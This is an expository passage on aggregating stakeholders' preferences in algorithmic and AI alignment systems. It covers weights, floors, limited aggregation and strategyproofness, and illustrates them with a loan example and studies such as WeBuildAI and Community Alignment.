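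Health agencies also use weights for need. In 2022, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what treatments to fund, adopted weights for the severity of an illness. Let $Q$ be the number of quality-adjusted life years that patients could expect without the illness, and let $q$ be the number they can expect with it under current treatment. The absolute shortfall is $Q - q$, and the proportional shortfall is $(Q - q)/Q$.

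| Weight on each year gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 years | Under 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 years | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | At least 18 years | At least 95% |

NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. A young patient who loses 13 of 40 expected years gets a weight of 1.2, while an old patient who loses 5 of 6 gets a weight of 1, despite having only one year left. Because the weights change at cut-offs, a slightly larger shortfall can raise the weight from 1.2 to 1.7.

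Income and severity weights apply to pounds and life years, which by themselves reveal little about how badly off a person is. But the applicant's scores in the loan table may already reflect how much money matters to a poor person. If they do, adding an income weight would count the applicant's poverty twice.

### Letting the parties set the weights

A designer can also ask the parties to set the weights. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call when they have food about to expire, staff choose a charity to receive it, and volunteers drive it there. The staff wanted help because a dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day, and because 20% of the charities were getting 70% of the donations.

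The parties' interests conflict. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food tends to stay there. Sending it where people need it most can mean longer drives, which makes it harder for the staff to find drivers.

Over a year, the researchers helped 23 participants build models of their views. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation. The charities differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how much they had received recently. A learning algorithm then estimated how much each factor mattered to the participant. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed all the sessions, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules.

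When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible charities. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives the charity in place $k$ out of $m$ in each ranking $m-k$ points. A dispatcher sees the top twelve charities and makes the final choice.

Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. The researchers averaged the weights that participants proposed and split each group's votes evenly among its members. The table compares the result with giving each model one vote.

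| Group | Models | Share with one vote per model | Share participants chose | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of 412 Food Rescue | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

So one staff member had about five times the voting power of a charity's representative. Participants said this was because staff are responsible for the operation and know about it. They gave donors the least power because donors are no longer involved once the food leaves their doors. The donors agreed, which makes this judgement more convincing than if only the other groups had made it.

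Asking participants to propose weights still leaves the designer some choices. The researchers averaged the proposals, which meant deciding that each participant's should count equally, and the people who eat the food had no vote of their own.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
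|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations between charities (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of charities that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | \$42,255 | \$40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

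The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. Choosing charities at random would have been even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. But these results came from a simulation that accounted for charities' opening hours and the types of food they accept, and not for volunteers turning down trips. The real dispatchers may also have had reasons for their choices that weren't in the data.

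The experiment also can't show how much the chosen weights mattered, because *WeBuildAI* compares the algorithm with dispatchers and random choice but not with the same 23 models under equal votes. The staff's models particularly emphasized travel time and how long a charity had gone without a donation, which could help explain the shorter trips and more even distribution. One volunteer still thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the organization less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

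The share of the votes a party needs to get its preferred outcome depends on the aggregation rule. If the loan system used the Borda rule, the applicant would need more than half the votes to get the full loan. Under the weighted sum, about 27% of the weight is enough if the other two parties split the rest equally. Participants who suggest percentages therefore need to know which rule the system will use.

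*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) applies a similar idea to public budgets. Participants decide how much different kinds of impact should count, and the algorithm gives each kind a matching share of a virtual budget, which is spent alongside the voters' budgets. Participants then get a receipt showing how their own virtual budgets were spent, so they can check what their influence achieved.

### When a minority's weight buys almost nothing

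Even a group that gets its full share of the weight may win far less than its share of the decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton showed this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) for a method proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). The method used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It represented each person's preferences as a list of numbers showing how much each feature of the outcome mattered to them, then averaged the lists to get a single set of preferences for the car.

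Feffer and colleagues considered a majority and a minority whose members each agree among themselves. They gave both groups' vectors the same length, so only the directions differ. Two groups with identical preferences have an angle of 0° between their vectors, and two groups that disagree about everything have an angle of 180°. If the minority's share of the population is $\alpha$ and the angle between the groups is $\varphi$, the average lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's vector, where

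$$\tan \psi = \frac{\alpha \sin \varphi}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha \cos \varphi}.$$

If the cases are spread evenly in all directions, the minority gets its way in a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed ones. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 4.3% |
| 180° | 0% |

The minority loses out most when it disagrees most with the majority. Suppose 70% of people want to favour large charities and 30% want to favour small ones just as strongly. The average is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ in favour of large charities. Only the direction of this average matters when ranking charities, so the larger one wins every time.

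In this model, averaging the vectors is the same as taking a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with each group's population share as its weight, so the result is a problem for weighted sums in general. If both groups care equally in every case, the larger one always wins with these weights, and no other fixed weights can make them take turns. When the groups are exactly opposed, raising the minority's weight from 30% to 49% wouldn't win it any disputes, while raising it to 51% would win it all of them. A defender of the weighted sum can reply that it isn't meant to guarantee each group a share of wins, and that a minority can still win where it cares much more than the majority does.

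Results can get worse if the groups misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed, no stable outcome exists.

They also considered taking the median of each number in the vectors, but in their two-group model this lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences gives the minority its proportional share on average, but few people would want a randomly chosen stranger to decide ethical questions about self-driving cars.

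Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a fixed rule that does better. Their "angular mean" chooses the vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the groups' vectors. With two groups, the chosen vector lies at an angle of $\alpha\varphi$ from the majority's, so the 30% minority wins 30% of disputes however strongly the groups disagree. They also proved that, with any number of groups and cases spread evenly in all directions, each group agrees with at least its population share of the pairwise rankings in the long run. Those rankings include pairs on which the groups already agree, so this guarantee is weaker than a proportional share of disputes.

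The choice of rule matters more when people are more divided. Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on data from the Moral Machine, 412 Food Rescue and a study of kidney allocation. The rules performed almost identically because people's preferences were fairly similar. When the researchers kept only the two most divisive features, the ordinary average gave some people in the kidney data less than a third of their proportional entitlement, while the angular mean gave everyone at least three times theirs.

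*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also used Moral Machine data and found a clearer difference. A single model trained on the combined data made the same choice as ordinary approval voting in 84% of rounds. Five proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and left the less satisfied groups better off.

### Testing whether the recommendation survives

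Since nobody can prove that one set of weights is right, a designer should check how far the weights can move before the recommendation changes. The simplest test changes one weight at a time. If all the weights start at 1, the full loan stays ahead until the bank's weight rises to 1.5, the regulator's rises to 2, or the applicant's falls to 0.75.

Several weights can also be wrong at once. The worst case for the full loan is that the applicant's weight is too high and the other two are too low. If each could be off by a factor of $k$, the full loan remains the recommendation only if $0.4/k > 0.3k$, so $k$ must be below about 1.15. This test is easy to automate because a weighted sum changes at a constant rate as each weight changes. To compare two actions, the designer only has to check the extreme case, with the highest weights for parties that prefer the alternative and the lowest for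 parties that prefer the recommendation.

The test should also include uncertainty about the units. Earlier, refusal lost only narrowly when each party's units could be off by a factor of one and a half. If the weights could also be off by 2%, the full loan would no longer be certain to beat refusal.

A designer can also try many sets of weights and count how often each action wins. The earlier shares of 53%, 29% and 18% included every possible set, even those that give the bank 99% of the weight. If every party must have at least 20%, the full loan wins with about 68% of the sets, the smaller loan with 32% and refusal with roughly one in a thousand. These percentages depend on which weights the designer allows, so they aren't probabilities that a recommendation is correct. The designer should fix the range before seeing the results, preferably using weights that the parties would defend.

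For a system that makes many decisions, running the same test on past cases shows how often the recommendation changes. Baharav and colleagues similarly repeated their comparison of rules with randomly varied voter weights, and their findings held up. A bank might find that most applications get the same answer under any reasonable weights, and send only the others to a loan officer.

Reporting the size of the difference also helps. With equal weights, the full loan leads the smaller one by 0.033, and with half the weight on the bank it trails by 0.025, so choosing the wrong loan would make little difference under either weighting. The system could tell the officer that it recommends the full loan unless the bank's interests should count at least one and a half times as much as each other stakeholder's. The officer can then consider whether the bank's interests deserve that much weight.

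## Limiting what one party can be made to lose

A weighted sum puts no limit on what one party can lose, because enough small gains to other people will outweigh any loss. For example, a bank might have to choose between two uses of its hardship fund. It could help one borrower keep their home, raising the borrower's reward from 0.05 to 0.95, or waive a small fee for 1,000 customers, raising each customer's reward from 0.800 to 0.801. The borrower would gain 0.90 and the customers a total of 1.00, so a system that adds rewards would waive the fee.

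Under rules that give priority to the worse off, it takes more customers to switch the recommendation to the fee. The switch happens at about 1,340 customers when adding square roots and at about 2,360 with the Nash product. Maximin helps the borrower however many customers there are.

### Whether small gains can outweigh a grave loss

People who accept full aggregation think the system is right to waive the fee once enough customers benefit. Each customer gains something, and a bank that refused no matter how many customers benefited would be treating one home as worth more than any number of smaller benefits.

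The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the standard counterexample to adding up losses across people. A technician lies trapped in a television transmitter room, in great pain, and rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match. If we add up the viewers' annoyance and the audience is large enough, we should leave him there until the match ends. The philosopher James Hart points out that this follows even if each viewer would suffer only a fleeting itch. Defenders of adding can reply that we shouldn't trust our reactions to such cases. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, cites John Broome and Michael Huemer for this reply.

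In 1977, John Taurek rejected adding up different people's losses. If five people each have a headache, nobody suffers five headaches. *Yeah, the numbers should count* quotes Taurek's explanation that what matters to him is "the loss to the individual", which is no greater because four others die too. If he could save either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin.

Saving Ben and Cara is surely better than saving Ben alone. If saving Ben alone is exactly as good as saving Ann, then saving Ben and Cara should be better than saving Ann, which Taurek denies. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his view leads to inconsistent choices. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, concedes that "better than" isn't transitive on Taurek's view but thinks the view is still tenable, given a suitable conception of value. Taurek's view would still be hard for a health service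 to use, since it would give a clinic for five patients no priority over a clinic for one.

Scanlon also compared people's objections "one by one", as Otsuka describes the general principle. This helps Jones, whose objection is stronger than any single viewer's. But taken strictly, it would also require saving one person from death rather than any number from paralysis, which many people find hard to accept. Scanlon therefore let the numbers count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory".

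These views lead to the same choice in the original loan table. The applicant has the largest single stake in the choice between any two actions, so comparing claims one at a time leads to the full loan, as adding does.

### Counting only claims that are strong enough

Scanlon's concession leads to limited aggregation, the view that the number of people affected matters only when the competing harms are close in size. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this view into a rule. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim it competes with. The rule picks the option that satisfies the largest total of claims that count.

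Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether many smaller claims can together outweigh a stranger's larger one. This is possible only if each person could permissibly put their own claim ahead of the stranger's. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on preventing it, even if the money could save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

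In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% would save the one life in both cases, and 4.1% thought that enough cases of either condition could outweigh the one life. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

The best-known objection to Voorhoeve's rule is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. In Mann's version, a rescuer can save one life, prevent 100 serious injuries or prevent a million headaches. Headaches count against injuries but not against death, 1,000 headaches outweigh one injury, and 100 injuries outweigh one death. If the rescuer can prevent only the injuries or the headaches, the rule requires preventing the headaches. If the rescuer can also save the life, the headaches no longer count and the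 rule requires preventing the injuries. The rescuer therefore has to find out whether the life can be saved before choosing between the other two options, even though the rule doesn't require saving it in either case.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works like this too. Someone with a spare room may keep it empty instead of housing an asylum seeker. Now suppose an old friend, whom the owner once promised the room, asks to stay. Leaving it empty would break the promise, but housing the asylum seeker would be a good enough reason to turn the friend away. The friend's request changes what the owner may do, even though the friend never gets the room. Voorhoeve thinks that, similarly, preventing headaches would be disrespectful to the dying person, but preventing grave injuries wouldn't be. Mann agrees that preventing the injuries seems right here, but argues that whether a claim counts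 should depend on which two options we are comparing, not on all the options available.

The reply doesn't work against the cases in *On limited aggregation* (Tomlin 2017). A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing a mild impairment or ten facing a severe one, and under the rule they go to the 100. Then they learn that a dying person is with the 100. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim in either group, the mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments then outweigh the one death, so the crew must go to the ten instead. It is hard to see how abandoning the dying person's group shows that person respect.

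The rule could instead compare each claim only with claims in the other group. The crew would then keep going, but identical claims could count on one side and not on the other. For example, one mild impairment could count because it competes with severe impairments, while a billion mild impairments in the opposing group do not count because they compete with a death. Tomlin fears that no rule for deciding which claims count avoids both problems.

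In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart shows that every view of this type also has the odd result that two groups that each lose separately can win when the choices are merged. Suppose five lost limbs outweigh one death, and 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. If we merge the two choices, the death and the paraplegias should win, because lost fingers don't count against a death. Hart answers that claims affect one another, just as a football team can lose despite having the better player in every position. That may be right, but it leaves a software designer with a problem, because a bank that processes two cases as one batch could get a different answer from a bank that processes them separately.

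A practical objection from the philosopher Daniel Hausman is that public health systems treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and the public doesn't protest. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments occasionally become grave, and that covering them may make people willing to pay more into the system. People do protest when minor treatments compete directly with lifesaving ones for money. In 1990, officials in Oregon caused an outcry by ranking tooth capping above treatment for appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness.

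A recommender that uses expected rewards also has to settle whether to test claims for strength before or after averaging over outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the home lowers the borrower's expected reward by 0.0009, slightly less than a customer gains from the fee waiver, so a system that tests after averaging will treat the two claims as similar. Tomlin reports that Otsuka would not let many people's small risks of death add up against a certain, serious harm to one person, which fits testing after averaging. Someone who cares about what finally happens to the unlucky borrower would test before averaging.

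### Rights and vetoes

A recommender can also limit losses by removing some actions before it weighs the rest. Rights can work this way. If applicants have a right not to be refused because of their ethnicity, the system removes any such refusal, whatever its total score. Even a supporter of full aggregation can accept this. As Tomlin notes, someone can think that we should prevent a large enough number of headaches rather than save a life, and still deny that we may kill a person to prevent them.

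A right can be violated even when the person it protects loses very little. If a bank wrongly refuses an applicant and another lender accepts them the next day, the refusal may hardly lower the applicant's reward, but the bank has still violated their right. Rights are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Every loan carries some risk of ruin, so a right never to be ruined by a loan would end lending. The designer therefore has to say how much risk is too much.

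A veto lets a party remove actions itself. If each party in the loan table removes its worst action, the bank removes the full loan and the applicant and the regulator both remove refusal, which leaves the smaller loan. But the restaurant applicant, who would rather be refused than get half the money, removes the smaller loan instead, so no action is left.

Vetoes need only rankings, so nobody has to compare rewards between parties. But a party can use its veto against a trivial loss. An unlimited veto is worse, because if the bank can block everything it likes less than refusal, the system will always refuse this loan.

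### Floors

Floors respond to the size of the loss. The rule maximizes the weighted sum as before, but only over actions, or lotteries over actions, that give each party $i$ at least a minimum reward $b_i$:

$$\max \sum_i w_i\, r_i \qquad \text{with } r_i \geq b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, develops this rule for AI models under the name "harm-bounded alignment".

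Suppose the bank in the loan table has a floor of 0.40 and all weights equal 1. The full loan gives the bank only 0.30, so the system's best option is an even lottery between the full loan and the smaller one, which gives the bank exactly 0.40 and has a total of 1.85.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as extra weight for the parties it protects. There are numbers $\eta_i \geq 0$ such that the chosen option also maximizes

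$$\sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)\, r_i,$$

and $\eta_i$ is zero for any party whose reward is above its floor. The extra weight is the price of the floor. Between the two loans, each 0.01 for the bank costs 0.005 overall, so the bank's extra weight is 0.5. That brings its weight to 1.5, where the full loan lost its lead in the earlier test of the weights. The two loans tie there, so the weights allow any lottery between them, and the floor selects the even one.

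As the floor rises, the loss from each further increase never gets smaller. Above 0.50, the lottery has to include refusal, each additional 0.01 for the bank requires giving up about 0.018, and the bank's effective weight jumps to 2.83.

This floor holds only on average, because half the time the lottery selects the full loan and the bank gets 0.30. If the designer wants every recommended action to meet the floor, only the smaller loan and refusal qualify, and the smaller loan has the larger sum. Without lotteries, the equivalence with weights can fail. If only the bank and the applicant count, no positive weights lead to the smaller loan, but a floor of 0.40 for the bank does.

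The same mathematics covers softer limits. With what Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, a party must accept a loss if the gain to everyone is large enough. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the exchange rate:

$$(1-\gamma) \times \text{party's loss} \;\leq\; \gamma \times \text{average gain}.$$

Compared with refusal, the smaller loan leaves the bank 0.30 worse off and the three parties 0.183 better off on average. The system may recommend the smaller loan once $\gamma$ reaches about 0.62, and the full loan once it reaches about 0.70. If $\gamma$ is zero, the system cannot recommend any option that leaves a party worse off than refusal would, so the bank regains its veto.

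### What floors did in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on people's choices about kidney patients, food donations, self-driving car accidents and answers from language models. The language model dataset, Community Alignment, contains more than 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators who had answered at least 20 questions and estimated how much each one cared about 15 features of an answer. They then scored how well each annotator would fare under different rules. A score of zero meant the annotator would do as well as if the model picked between two answers at random, and a negative score counted as harm.

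Without floors, some annotators ended up with negative welfare, whether the model maximized total welfare, learned from everyone's pooled comparisons or imitated randomly chosen annotators. Annotators were at risk if their preferences conflicted with the model's on the questions it had to answer. Floors kept everyone at or above the chosen minimum but lowered average welfare, which dropped further as the floor rose towards zero.

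Most of the loss to the other annotators came from a few people whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off. A developer who looks only at the average therefore has a motive to leave such people out of the pool, and a floor doesn't protect anyone who is left out.

A clear advantage of a floor at zero is that the floor itself requires no comparison between people, because multiplying a person's estimated preferences by ten doesn't change whether they are above it. The researchers also tried a floor that lets each person lose at most 5% of their own best possible result, which has the same advantage. With this floor too, a few people accounted for almost all of the effect on others.

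The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates of people's preferences are. The researchers checked how often their model correctly predicted choices it hadn't seen. They also recalculated each person's welfare with a more flexible model and compared the results.

| Dataset | People tested | Main disagreement | Choices predicted | Correlation with flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 77 | How much features matter | 87.8% | 0.94 |
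| Food donations | 19 | How much features matter | 79.5% | 0.95 |
| Car accidents | 200 | Which direction is better | 60.1% | 0.91 |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | Which direction is better | 74.5% | 0.79 |

Floors should matter most where people want opposite things, but the model predicts choices least well on those datasets, so an annotator whom the system places safely above the floor may actually be below it. These results are also calculated from estimated preferences. Nobody trained a language model with floors and asked the annotators whether they felt better served.

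The floors apply to each person's average over all the questions, so good answers on some can offset a bad answer on another. A bank that makes thousands of loans can accept that, but an applicant who applies once has no other answers to offset a bad one.

### When floors conflict, and who sets them

The theorem assumes that at least one option meets every floor. In the loan table, the smaller loan gives everyone at least 0.50. A lottery that chooses the full loan with probability 0.4, the smaller loan with 0.2 and refusal with 0.4 would raise the common floor to 0.54. This is a poor trade-off because it raises the minimum by 0.04 but lowers the total from 1.80 to 1.62 and leaves the applicant with a 40% chance of getting nothing.

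If the bank and the applicant both have a floor of 0.60, no action or lottery meets both. The designer then needs a fallback, which can decide the outcome. Giving the bank's floor priority leads to refusal. Giving the applicant's floor priority leaves both loans available, and the system recommends the full loan because it has the higher sum. Lowering both floors equally until some action meets them leads to the smaller loan. The system could also pass the case to a loan officer, which is probably best if such conflicts are rare. If they are common, the floors are too high.

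The baseline matters just as much. Random choice is a convenient baseline for comparing language models, but it works badly for a single loan. Choosing among the three actions at random would give the bank 0.533, the applicant 0.55 and the regulator 0.567. If each party must get at least that much, the only acceptable lottery is the random choice itself. Using refusal as the baseline leads to refusal, as it did in Nash bargaining.

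Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, and leave open who that should be. They add that developers already have similar, less visible power when they choose the annotators. Letting each party name its own floor wouldn't solve this, because a higher floor never hurts the party it protects as long as the other floors can still be met. A bank that could live with 0.30 has an incentive to claim it needs 0.50, which would change the recommendation from the full loan to the smaller one.

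## Guarding against misreported preferences

A bank that would overstate its floor could also misstate its rewards. If the system simply adds up the reported rewards, honest reports lead to the full loan, which gives the bank 0.30. If the bank reports 0 for the full loan, the system recommends the smaller loan, which gives the bank 0.50. The applicant can lie in response, and the bank can then respond to that.

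| Reports | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.25 | Full loan |
| Bank reports 0 for the full loan | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.25 | Smaller loan |
| Applicant also reports 0 for the smaller loan | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.25 | Full loan |
| Bank also reports 1 for the smaller loan | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.25 | Smaller loan |

The applicant can't usefully respond, because rewards can't go below 0 or above 1. The bank's and the applicant's exaggerations cancel out, so the regulator's slight preference for the smaller loan determines the outcome. The system was meant to weigh how much each party cares, but it now does little more than count votes.

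The bank could also tell a much subtler lie. Its reward of 0.30 for the full loan depends on scoring full repayment at 1. If it scored full repayment at 0.55 instead, that reward would drop to about 0.19, which is low enough for the smaller loan to be recommended. An outsider would struggle to prove that the 0.55 score was false.

Maximin and the Nash product are no safer. Both pick the smaller loan when everyone reports honestly, but under either rule the applicant can get the full loan by reporting 0 for the smaller one.

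### Why honest reporting is so hard to guarantee

A rule is strategyproof if no party can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, under certain conditions, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships. The conditions are that the rule chooses among three or more actions without using chance, accepts any strict rankings, and picks an action whenever every party ranks it first.

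Asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't help. Suppose two of the bank's possible reports put the actions in the same order but led to different recommendations. One recommendation ranks higher in that order, so if the bank's honest report led to the lower one, it would submit the other report. A strategyproof rule that recommends a single action can therefore use only the order.

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof that resembles the earlier one for Arrow's theorem. Suppose the bank ranks refusal first, the other two rank it last, and the rule still picks refusal. If the applicant could change the outcome by submitting another ranking, they would, since they prefer any other action. If the bank could change it by reordering the two loans below refusal, a bank that truly held the new order would gain by submitting the old one. So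 if no one can gain by misreporting, refusal wins whenever the bank ranks it first, whatever the others report.

A further step extends the bank's power to the other actions. Ninjbat then shows that any group of two or more parties with this power contains a smaller group that also has it. All the parties together have this power, because the rule follows unanimous first choices. Repeatedly shrinking the group leaves a single party, the dictator.

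The theorem guarantees only that somebody can gain by lying in at least one case. The rule described earlier picks the action that beats both others by majority, or the regulator's favourite if no action does. Under that rule, some party can gain by lying in 24 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 11%. The restaurant case is one of them. The rule recommends the smaller loan, the applicant's last choice, but an applicant who falsely ranks refusal first will get refusal instead.

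*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that when voters' rankings of three options are random, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of getting a result they prefer. The exceptions are voting rules that are close to a dictatorship or almost never pick one of the three options.

### Letting chance decide

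In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use lotteries. Such a rule is strategyproof if lying never raises a party's expected reward, whatever rewards lie behind its ranking. This condition is demanding because, when a party swaps two neighbouring actions in its ranking, probability may move only between those two. Otherwise the swap would change the party's chance of getting one of its top few actions, and a party that cared almost only about getting one of them would gain by reporting the swapped ranking when the original was true, or the reverse.

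Gibbard proved that, with three or more options and strict rankings, only mixtures of two kinds of rule are strategyproof. One kind consults a single party, and the other chooses between two fixed options. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) shows that letting a random party decide is the best strategyproof rule for picking actions that many parties rank first, while a majority vote between two options is best for avoiding actions that many rank last.

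If each party in the loan table has a one-third chance of deciding, the bank would choose refusal, the applicant the full loan and the regulator the smaller loan. The expected total is

$$\frac{1.25 + 1.90 + 1.80}{3} = 1.65,$$

compared with 1.90 for the sum's choice when everyone is honest. A majority vote between two randomly drawn actions does better here. The smaller loan wins in two of the three possible pairs and the full loan in the third, so the expected total is 1.83. But if all three parties liked the smaller loan best, this rule would still leave it out of the vote a third of the time.

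A designer who wants to avoid such results can require that the rule never pick an action when every party prefers another. Choosing a party at random is then the only strategyproof option, and treating the parties equally requires giving them equal chances, as Brandl (2015) explains in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*. But under this rule a compromise can never win unless it is some party's favourite. Suppose there are three parties, each with a favourite worth 1 to that party and 0 to the other two, and a compromise worth 0.9 to all three. The compromise has a total value of 2.7, but whichever party is chosen will pick its own favourite, which has a total value of 1.

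### Medians and payments

The median rule avoids lotteries by requiring preferences to be single-peaked, in which case nobody gains by lying. It picks the median party's favourite, which here is the smaller loan, with a total of 1.80. The bank's favourite is refusal, so the bank can change the median only by claiming to want the full loan, which would move the result further from refusal.

This is only 0.10 worse than the full loan, but the rule would give the same answer if the applicant had ten times as much at stake. The rule is also no longer strategyproof for the restaurant applicant, who prefers refusal to the smaller loan and can get refusal by naming it as their favourite.

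The designer can also add fixed votes, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. Adding two votes for either refusal or the full loan would make that option the median. The rule stays strategyproof in both cases, so preventing lies doesn't determine how much influence each party should have.

Payments can protect the sum itself. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Stanford's chapter describes, each party pays for the effect of its presence on the others. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest reported total, party $i$ pays

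$$\max_a \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a) - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the best total the others could have had without party $i$, and the second is the total they actually get. Under the full loan, the bank and the regulator get 0.90 between them. They could have had 1.20 without the applicant, so the applicant pays 0.30 and the other two pay nothing. If the bank lied to get the smaller loan, it would gain 0.20 but pay 0.30.

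Each party does best by reporting its preferences truthfully, because its reward minus its payment equals everyone's total reward, less an amount it can't affect. Each party therefore wants the system to maximize the true total.

For a loan, this would charge the applicant a fee on top of the interest because the bank and the regulator would have preferred a different outcome. The money can't go to the bank, because the bank would then have a reason to exaggerate its losses. The calculation also assumes that a given payment reduces every party's reward by the same amount, which is doubtful when one of them is poor.

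The Stanford chapter adds that the mechanism is vulnerable to collusion and fake identities. In the loan example, the bank and the regulator could both report 0 for the full loan and 1 for the smaller one. The smaller loan would win, and neither would pay anything, because neither report alone would change the result.

### Voting on one question at a time

A designer has more options because a language model has to settle many questions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that uses people's reported preferences to work out which of two answers to a question each person would choose. The rule counts these choices as votes, and more votes for an answer never make the model less likely to give it. The designer can use a simple majority, a higher threshold, or a lottery in which each answer's chance is proportional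 to its votes.

Every rule of this type is strategyproof in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model. Exaggerating doesn't help because only the direction of a preference counts, and a vote on one question can't affect another. Gibbard's 1977 result allowed any ranking of the possible outcomes, but Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that rewards add up across questions. These assumptions rule out many preferences, so more rules are strategyproof.

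Once the other parties have reported, the results a party could bring about through its own report form a menu, and a strategyproof rule must give the party its favourite item on that menu. When the other two parties report honestly, the bank's menu contains both the full loan and the smaller one, under either the plain sum or the median rule. The bank prefers the smaller loan. If it reports honestly, the plain sum gives it the full loan and so fails the test, while the median rule gives it the smaller one.

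Voting separately on each question can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on three proposals. Under each proposal, two of them gain 1 and the third loses 5, with a different person losing each time. All three proposals pass by two votes to one, and everyone ends up with $1 + 1 - 5 = -3$. They would all have preferred to reject all three proposals, but none of them could have improved their own result by lying.

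Choosing a random person to decide each question is a special case of this voting, in which each answer's probability equals its share of the vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare as this method, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. They also prove that the method's total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total, depending on people's preferences.

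The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. If an answer raises the welfare of 99 people by 0.01 each and lowers one person's by 10, a random decider will almost always choose it. This pattern was generally absent from the four datasets used to test floors, and the loss of total welfare in them was limited. That is reassuring for similar uses, but a developer who expects a small group to have much more at stake than everyone else shouldn't rely on this result.

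### Annotators who lie

Wojtowicz and colleagues take people's reported preferences as known, but a developer usually has to estimate them from comparisons of answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether annotators can exploit this process.

Annotators can manipulate two existing methods designed for people who disagree. In one example, the first annotator cares only about humour and the second only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for detail. A method that adds the two annotators' rewards picks A, by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike detail as much as the second likes it, their reported preferences about detail cancel and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first annotator's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

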